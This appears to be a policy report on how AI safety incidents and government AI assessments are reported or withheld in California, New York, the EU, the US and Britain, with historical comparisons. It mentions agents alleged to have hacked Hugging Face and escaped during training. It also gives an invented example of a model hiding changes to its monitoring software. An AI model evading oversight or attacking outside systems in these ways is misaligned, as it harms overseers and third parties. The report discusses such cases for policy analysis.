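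Bonta therefore used older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he sued for public nuisance and unfair competition. The fullest count of OpenAI's incidents came from his investigation rather than from the legislature's reporting system for frontier AI.

### What a summary of three incidents would show

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It has not had to publish anything yet. In August 2026 its web page for the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, had a portal for submitting reports but no summary of those received.

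Because the definition is so narrow, the first annual report could truthfully list no incidents at all for the year in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But suppose that in a later year Cal OES reviews these three invented cases:

- In March, an AI agent doing research inside Company A hides changes it has made to the software that monitors it. Staff discover this by chance six weeks later.
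- In July, the same model does it again, although Company A had told Cal OES that the problem was fixed.
- In October, criminals steal a model from Company B and use it to attack a hospital, injuring two patients. They still have the model.

An anonymised summary might list three critical safety incidents that developers reported on time. Two would involve deception by a model in internal use, and one would involve stolen weights and injury. Readers would learn that serious incidents happen, that companies report them, and that most of that year's incidents took place inside a company.

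| What the reader could not tell | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| One model caused both cases of deception | Two companies with one problem each would suggest a fault common to the industry |
| The second case followed a repair | The company could not reliably correct its model |
| Staff took six weeks to notice the first, and did so by luck | There may be other cases that nobody has found |
| The thieves still have the model | Hospitals remain in danger |

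Cal OES could include most of this without naming anyone. The law excludes only information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws prohibit releasing. But few companies train frontier models, and the hospital attack would have been in the news, so readers might still identify those involved. Cautious officials might therefore publish only the total.

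The total would also be hard to interpret. If it rose from three to six the next year while companies ran four times as many AI agents, the number of incidents per agent would have halved. The total might also rise because monitoring improved. To understand why it changed, readers would need to know how much companies use their agents and how they detect incidents.

The summary would also come late. A company that discovered an incident in January 2027 would have to tell Cal OES within 15 days, but the public might not read about it until the January 2028 report.

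### New York's changes to the same model

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act shares California's definitions of frontier models, large developers and critical safety incidents, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* improves on SB 53's handling of information. It gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. As under SB 53, developers send confidential summaries about internal use every three months, but they can choose another schedule only if the state agrees. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the incident reports and summaries and may share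 both with other government bodies.

That office must publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it. Its annual reports, due from 2028, will contain anonymised incident data and may include anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It can also consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation. New York could therefore require developers to disclose how long each incident lasted and whether it was a repeat, without amending the law.

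If the federal government creates its own reporting system, both states could let companies comply by following a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict. New York would still receive a copy of every incident report, but SB 53 does not guarantee that California would.

### The European Union's duties and alerts

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses *systemic risk*, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

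Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Stix and colleagues note that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers have to assess and mitigate. Its definition includes cases in which people can regain control, so developers must consider failures well short of a permanent catastrophe. The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days, even if it injures nobody.

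An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore be reportable in Europe. The main model in that attack was unreleased, however, and a developer might argue that it falls under the Act's exemption for research and testing on models not yet on the market. This exemption matters for early warning because the strongest models spend months inside companies before release.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

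The AI Act also has a formal warning procedure. Under Article 90, the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office may issue a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing a board of representatives from the member states, the Commission may use its powers to investigate. If the panel needs more information for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it from the developer.

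This procedure specifies who may issue an alert and who receives it, which most of the assessments described so far leave open. It has no numerical threshold, and "reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. That is sensible for an early warning, provided officials expect many false alerts. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it. Confidentiality protects developers from mistaken suspicions, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether the Commission has ignored a correct one. Publishing the number of alerts and the Commission's response to each, perhaps six months later, would reveal this with little harm to the companies.

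| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ (presumption) |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What companies publish | Frameworks; risk summaries at release | Frameworks; risk summaries at release | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
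| What officials make available | Annual anonymised incident report from 2027 | List of large developers; annual report from 2028 | List of models with systemic risk |

### Secrecy, cost and vagueness

Companies object that wider publication would expose trade secrets, as Sam McCandlish argued when Anthropic redacted METR's report. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by allowing redactions, but it requires developers to keep the full text for five years. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reply that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the industry's technical measures. They also think the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity, though they would make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack.

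The strength of this reply depends on the kind of information published. A competitor would learn almost nothing about building better models from the number of incidents or how long staff took to stop one. For example, Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes on 20 September but let the training run continue for another two hours. That is useful evidence about oversight and reveals no method. McCandlish's objection is stronger for details of how a company sped up its research. If details would help attackers exploit an open flaw, officials could delay publication until the developer has repaired it.

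The cost of compliance worried both industry and politicians. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that SB 53 could discourage start-ups, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz feared that it would strengthen the largest companies. Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states responded by reserving most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A compliance team costing $5 million a year would take at most 1% of such a company's revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, such as its intended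 uses, and report critical incidents.

A wider definition of an incident would raise costs, including for the government. If five companies each reported 80 incidents a year and an analyst needed two days for each, the work would take 800 working days a year, or fewer than four full-time analysts. That workload is manageable, but the agency would have to find people who understand the reports, and AI companies can pay them far more.

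The complaint that anonymised summaries are too general is harder to answer. Outside scientists would lack the data they need to look for patterns, even though anyone can read the companies' frameworks. Cal OES may pass full incident reports to legislators, but legislators have no clear route to the summaries on internal use. A standard list of facts for every incident, such as how long it went undetected, how long it took to stop and whether it had happened before, would solve much of the problem without identifying anyone.

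Publishing a report does not help if the report is wrong. Independent audits are one check. *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (CBS News) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors. Employees are another check, but *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most engineers.

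### Proposals for wider powers

After the summer's hacks, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The proposals came out on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that they would shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, protect contractors and former employees who raise concerns, and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, which now choose their own. A METR employee told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

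Fist and colleagues would require less by law. Their mandates would cover risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a model should behave. They want companies to voluntarily publish information about the science of AI progress and about their own automation of research. This limits the burden on companies if automation turns out to be harmless. But measures of automation are among the most important for early warning, and voluntary reporting would leave them open to the selective disclosure that Bonta alleges. A better compromise would be to make companies report these measures confidentially to the government, which could then publish them as ranges.

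Fist and colleagues describe two federal bills from 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risk from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Companies would therefore have to report a capability before it caused any harm, which SB 53 does not require.

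The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the government do more of the assessment itself. Developers of advanced models would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme that would estimate the likelihood of loss of control and other dangerous incidents. Stix and colleagues quote the bill's definition of loss of control as including a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, this covers a coding agent that edits a file its user told it to leave alone. The definition would therefore cover nearly every failure, unlike SB 53's category, which covers almost none. Such broad wording suits a testing programme, where officials look for early signs, better than it would suit emergency reporting.

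Britain has no law of this kind. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and it has no statutory power to obtain access to models. AISI depends on cooperation from companies, which does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

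The committee wants ministers, answerable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept, while SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. The committee's approach is better in principle, because a right of access lets officials see what is happening but doesn't establish when they should intervene. Britain would find it difficult to apply, however, because American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would give it little power over a model that a company in California uses only internally.

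The United States has more direct power over those companies, but President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto federal legislation. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract enough support to override a veto. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted for such a law, an override would require up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Congressional committees can act sooner because they can already question company staff under oath. Wiblin suggests asking whether any company has withheld safety test results because they were too embarrassing to publish.

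## Warnings issued without their evidence: the United States in 2026

The federal government has also withheld its own findings. In 2026 it published detailed tests of Chinese AI models, but not the rules it uses to review American models before release, or its reasons for forcing Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. In December it warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in encryption now in use, but did not say which encryption.

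### Public tests of Chinese models

The published tests came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's assessments from earlier in 2026 carry the older name. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

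In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to let anyone download it.

The testers used two main exercises. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

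The second exercise was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview had first completed it in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The average understates what a patient attacker could do. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, since a true rate of 1% or 30% could have produced the same result.

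UK AISI and CAISI also listed the weaknesses of their assessment. The network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its overall hacking score was based only on ExploitBench. ExploitBench is public, and anyone can run an open-weight model, so outside researchers can repeat that part of the assessment.

### Whether the choice of models affects credibility

CAISI has reasonable grounds for concentrating on Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* adds that American developers, unlike Chinese developers, publish extensive test results. It counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026.

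But the Commerce Department also promotes American industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, lists ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among its tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that CAISI's 2025 evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". In 2026 CAISI placed a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American leaders and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. Both results could be right, because they combine different tests, but a reader may wonder whether CAISI would have been as ready to publish a finding that the gap was steady.

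Some of NIST's findings favour Chinese developers. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) reported that the model seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. AISI's participation also makes the Kimi K3 assessment more credible, since Britain has less interest than the United States in making American companies look good.

The selection therefore distorts the overall picture more than the individual numbers. By the testers' own figures, the strongest American models were far better than Kimi K3 at attacking a network, yet they appear in the assessment only for comparison. The most advanced hacking abilities were thus in models that CAISI did not assess publicly in the same detail. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public versions keep, so the scores do not show that these models were more dangerous in ordinary use.

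In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials also told CAISI to stop issuing model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI still published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why its latest ones omitted findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship.

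ABC News reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, and that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that political staff might soften CAISI's findings, while others hoped the move would bring it more money and influence. Nobody has shown that officials altered a result. But while publication is suspended, the public can't infer anything from the lack of a report on a model, because CAISI may have found no danger, found a serious one, or never tested the model.

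### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The process includes classified benchmarking of the models.

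Officials finished the framework around the end of July and told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release test results or say who took part. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is public knowledge because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

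The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the documents. A White House spokesperson had defended the secrecy, saying that even if material was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In September the government released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called only "very partly" revealing in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

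On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. The government cited freedom of information exemptions for classified material, material protected by other laws, and privileged government communications, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

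Secrecy is hard to accept in a framework that companies are supposed to follow voluntarily. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could withhold details useful to attackers and still publish which models the framework covers and the criteria for judging them. The secrecy may also weaken the framework, since companies that were not briefed could decline to join something they know little about, as Semafor reported.

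### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic had to suspend access. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain "trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal.

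Lutnick said that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Customers could see only that a model became unavailable and returned 19 days later. Without the letters, outsiders could not tell which ability had caused the concern, what level of it would have been acceptable, or whether the new safeguards had solved the problem.

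Other developers could not learn much from this either. Two weeks after the first letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". A published threshold would have let companies test for the dangerous ability before release and fix the problem themselves.

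The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate. It objects that the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". Outsiders could not have distinguished a justified safety measure from retaliation. If the grounds were good, publishing them would have protected the officials as well as the company.

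### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Gongora's *Digital security* gives the example of multiplying two large prime numbers, which is far easier than recovering them from the product. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on this difference in difficulty. Another common method uses elliptic curves. Because a powerful quantum computer could break both, governments have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

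On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new American post-quantum standards. An unreleased version of Claude had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, outside cryptographers examined the work and concluded that an attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The attack is therefore not a practical threat.

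Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American government networks, urged the owners of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the NSA referred to "discoveries" affecting current encryption, made by several unnamed AI companies. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption.

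Many readers assumed that the NSA meant the lattice papers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* presented the warning as a result of those papers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* also linked the two. This confusion could have done harm, because anyone who believed that the new standards were the problem had a reason to delay adopting them and keep relying on the older methods to protect their data.

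OpenAI and Anthropic corrected the mistake on 5 December. In a joint statement, they said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

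Britain had confirmed part of this on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no specifics either, but said that post-quantum methods already protected 70% of British internet traffic and that people need not worry about their bank accounts.

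Matthew Prince, head of the internet security company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him, and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Gongora reports that Prince could not yet disclose precise details. Readers therefore could not tell whether the discovery made an attack practical or only somewhat easier.

| Statement | What a reader could check | What a reader had to trust |
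|---|---|---|
| AI found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Two rival companies and agencies in two countries said so | Which algorithms, and how much weaker they are |
| The threat is not immediate | Almost nothing | Estimates of the time and computing power an attack needs |
| The new post-quantum standards are unaffected | The standards are public, and outsiders study them | That nobody can adapt the secret methods to them |
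| OpenAI and Anthropic will switch by mid-2027 | Which encryption their public websites use | Progress on their internal systems |

Cryptocurrency investors also had to guess. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, as Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* points out, so it would be exposed if Prince's advice was right. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter offered two explanations: a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to break the older methods, or the NSA was worried about the lattice research. The first would threaten bitcoin's current protection, while the second mainly concerned the standards that might replace it. Investors could not price the risk sensibly without knowing which explanation was right.

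The phrase "no immediate threat" is also of limited use to an organisation with long-lived secrets, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption and must keep each patient record private for ten years. A record encrypted just before the change must stay secret until 14 years from now. If attackers can break the old method eight years from now, the hospital is already too late to protect all its records.

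It is unclear from the official timetables how urgent the change is. The American government wants federal systems to finish by 2030. The NCSC told organisations to keep to its existing dates, which are 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what they found, brought their move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. This may be the most informative part of their statement, because moving quickly is expensive. But AI companies are also unusually attractive targets and can change their systems faster than a hospital can, so their deadline is not necessarily right for others.

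### Reasons to withhold, and how far they go

The fear of helping attackers is well founded in the cryptography case. Attackers could use a published method at once, while replacing the encryption in every bank, hospital and satellite takes years. Hostile researchers could learn where to look from even the name of an algorithm. Defenders would gain little from the full method, since the remedy is to adopt post-quantum cryptography either way. The name would mainly help them decide what to replace first.

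Secrecy may not last long, though, because two companies made these discoveries separately within months, and a third laboratory could well do the same. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, cites the Financial Times as saying that neither company's security is good enough to stop a foreign state's spies. Withholding the method probably delays criminals more than it delays governments. The delay allows time for repairs, but this helps only if the people responsible know the repairs are urgent.

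AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies answered that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their argument supports continuing to look for weaknesses, but not publishing every weakness they find.

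Intelligence sources need protection too. The June letter to Anthropic reportedly relied on controls aimed at foreign military and intelligence users, so officials may have known something about who wanted the models. If so, a full explanation would have revealed how they knew. But they could still have said which ability worried them and what safeguards would be enough. The British government similarly publishes a risk register based on classified assessments. In the cryptography case, the discoveries came from the companies' own tests, so protecting sources is a much weaker reason for withholding the evidence.

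A third worry is that companies will stop cooperating. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, and a developer that expects embarrassing headlines may refuse to share an unreleased model. Companies also guard their trade secrets, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. But not every company has wanted secrecy. OpenAI pressed for a stronger CAISI, and the companies themselves clarified the cryptography warning. The government could also depend less on goodwill by requiring access by law.

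Officials may also want to avoid alarm. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, a Czech report, cites Axios on the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping people who would misuse AI. Events that week suggest that vagueness is a poor way to prevent panic. Rumours were circulating that AI had cracked RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, and one security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought the rumour had prompted the NSA's advisory.

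The lattice papers also caused rumours, but experts could answer them. Within days, outside cryptographers had read the papers, quantified the attack and told organisations to carry on adopting the new standards. One of them, Christopher Peikert, thought the work made some related designs look more secure. Anthropic could publish the lattice work because it was harmless in practice, so the comparison with the secret discoveries is not entirely fair. Publishing a usable attack in full might have caused more alarm, and with better reason.

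### What publication makes possible

Outside reviewers catch errors that an agency's own staff may share. They can compare CAISI's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models with an independent index and ask why the two differ, but they cannot check the secret framework's results this way. If the government's tests miss a dangerous ability, the public may learn of it only after the model's release.

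Publication also helps people prepare. The NSA pointed out that some security functions built into hardware are difficult or impossible to update later, so a buyer who chooses the wrong equipment may have to replace it. Its advisory listed practical steps, such as inventorying existing encryption and writing the new standards into purchase contracts, which were useful without the underlying mathematics. The June letters contained nothing comparable for hospitals, banks and foreign governments. If Mythos 5 could break into their systems, they could have used a description of the weaknesses it exploited to make repairs before a Chinese model acquired the same ability.

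The public needs more than a list of precautions to hold the government accountable. The Center for American Progress warns that under secret rules, a president could give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, or hold back one company's product while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public cannot check. The companies say that they reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly, but the dates are missing, so outsiders also cannot tell whether the government took days or months to warn anyone.

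### Partial forms of publication

*Delayed release* suits information that becomes less dangerous with time. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before disclosing it. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption needs a much longer delay, because thousands of organisations have to replace their systems. The government could set a date for reviewing whether secrecy is still needed, such as the 2030 federal deadline, and publish its reasons if it extended the delay. Without a date, officials can neglect to release the information. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months while its leaders hesitated.

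The companies could make a delay more trustworthy by publishing a digital fingerprint of their findings now. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can reconstruct the text from it. When the companies released the document, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the text had not been changed.

A public summary with a classified annex would work better for the testing framework. The summary could define the models covered, name the officials in charge and their legal authority, and explain how a company can challenge a decision. The annex could hold the test questions and any intelligence. Officials might move everything awkward into the annex, so someone independent should check what they put there. Protect Democracy's lawsuit asks a court to do part of that checking after the fact, which is slow when a new model appears every few weeks.

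*Confidential review by legislators* would be a quicker check. Members of both parties could read the June letters and ask officials whether the evidence justified them. But legislators need technical staff with security clearances, and they cannot tell voters what they have seen. They also need the power to insist on an answer. Khanna gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to explain why CAISI had stopped publishing, and CAISI was still not publishing in November. The Center for American Progress wants a law requiring disclosure and court review whenever a model is restricted, and perhaps allowing Congress to overturn the restriction.

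Much of the December warning's credibility came from a second government's confirmation. The NCSC has its own experts, and endorsing a false discovery would damage its reputation. But Whitehouse did not say whether its experts had worked through the mathematics or relied on an American summary. If they saw only a summary, they could have repeated an American mistake. Disclosing which they had done would not help attackers.

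A panel of outside experts could check the secret findings independently of both governments. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members assessed the lattice papers, is already such a panel. If a few of its members examined the findings under a confidentiality agreement, they could say publicly whether the weaknesses were real, roughly how much computing power an attack would take, and whether the official deadlines left enough time.

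## What earlier public warnings show about trust and use

Public assessments of AI are too recent to judge how well they served their readers. Governments have issued warnings about other rare and disputed dangers for decades, and official reviews have examined how well several of those warnings worked. Four are useful for comparison: an American estimate of the risk from nuclear reactors, Britain's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, the colour-coded terrorism alerts introduced after the September 2001 attacks, and a financial warning that senior officials receive in private. Researchers have also tested some explanations for what went wrong, mostly with weather warnings and official statistics.

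### A probability for nuclear accidents

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Commission maintained that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but its only evidence was a poll of experts. When it updated the study in the mid-1960s, it estimated greater damage because reactors had become larger.

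*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to calculate the missing probability of a major reactor accident. In the first, a contractor could show only that a reactor would have a major accident no more than once in 500 years, which would allow up to two accidents a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. The second produced a probability so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The Commission's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish the update.

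Opponents of nuclear power knew that the update existed, and after a senator asked for the update, the Commission promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. His team used *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of broken valves, pumps and power supplies that could cause it. Rasmussen warned before he started that the result would be imprecise.

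The Reactor Safety Study came out in October 1975, after the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator. The NRC announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It estimated that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that Rasmussen's team had made the margins of error too narrow. The team lacked data on many kinds of failure and could not properly measure the chance that one cause would disable several safety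 systems at once. It had also evaded some good criticisms of the draft. The reviewers criticized the executive summary most strongly. The public and policymakers read it far more than the rest, but it understated the uncertainty and did not show the full extent of the harm an accident could do.

Operating experience could not have settled the matter. As a rule of thumb, N years of operation without an accident give 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/N per year. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had an informal goal of no more than one major accident per million years of reactor operation. Confirming that reactors met it would have taken about 3 million years of operation without a major accident, or 3,000 years with 1,000 reactors.

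In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the summary. The NRC no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported the method, and told its staff they could use the study's numbers to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any decision. It also had staff send the critique to everyone known to have received the study. According to the NRC's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, a senior official recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff".

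Ten weeks later, a small loss of cooling water and mistakes by operators destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. More than three years earlier, Rasmussen's team had identified both as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues had pointed out in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The warning was useful, but the public argument was about the study's estimate of total risk. After the accident, official inquiries called for more use of the study's method, and by 1982 the NRC was using it to set priorities for inspections and research.

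This history supports publishing the steps of a risk pathway even when nobody can defend an estimate of the overall probability. It also shows how much a summary matters. The summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report has a small example of the same fault. It gives the share of software flaws that an AI agent found but omits that competition organisers had planted them.

The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest resembles that of AI companies, which sell a technology and supply most of the evidence about its dangers. The technical comparison is weaker because engineers could measure how often a valve failed, and a reactor stays much the same for decades, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. If reactor analysts made their margins of error too narrow even with these advantages, AI analysts should expect to do worse.

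### The Iraq dossier and its missing caveats

On 24 September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to support its policy of forcing the country to disarm. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, took responsibility for the text, and had never produced a public document before. The table compares some of the JIC's confidential assessments with what the public heard.

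| Subject | The JIC's confidential assessments | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the intelligence | "Sporadic and patchy" (March 2002) | "Extensive, detailed and authoritative" (Blair in Parliament) |
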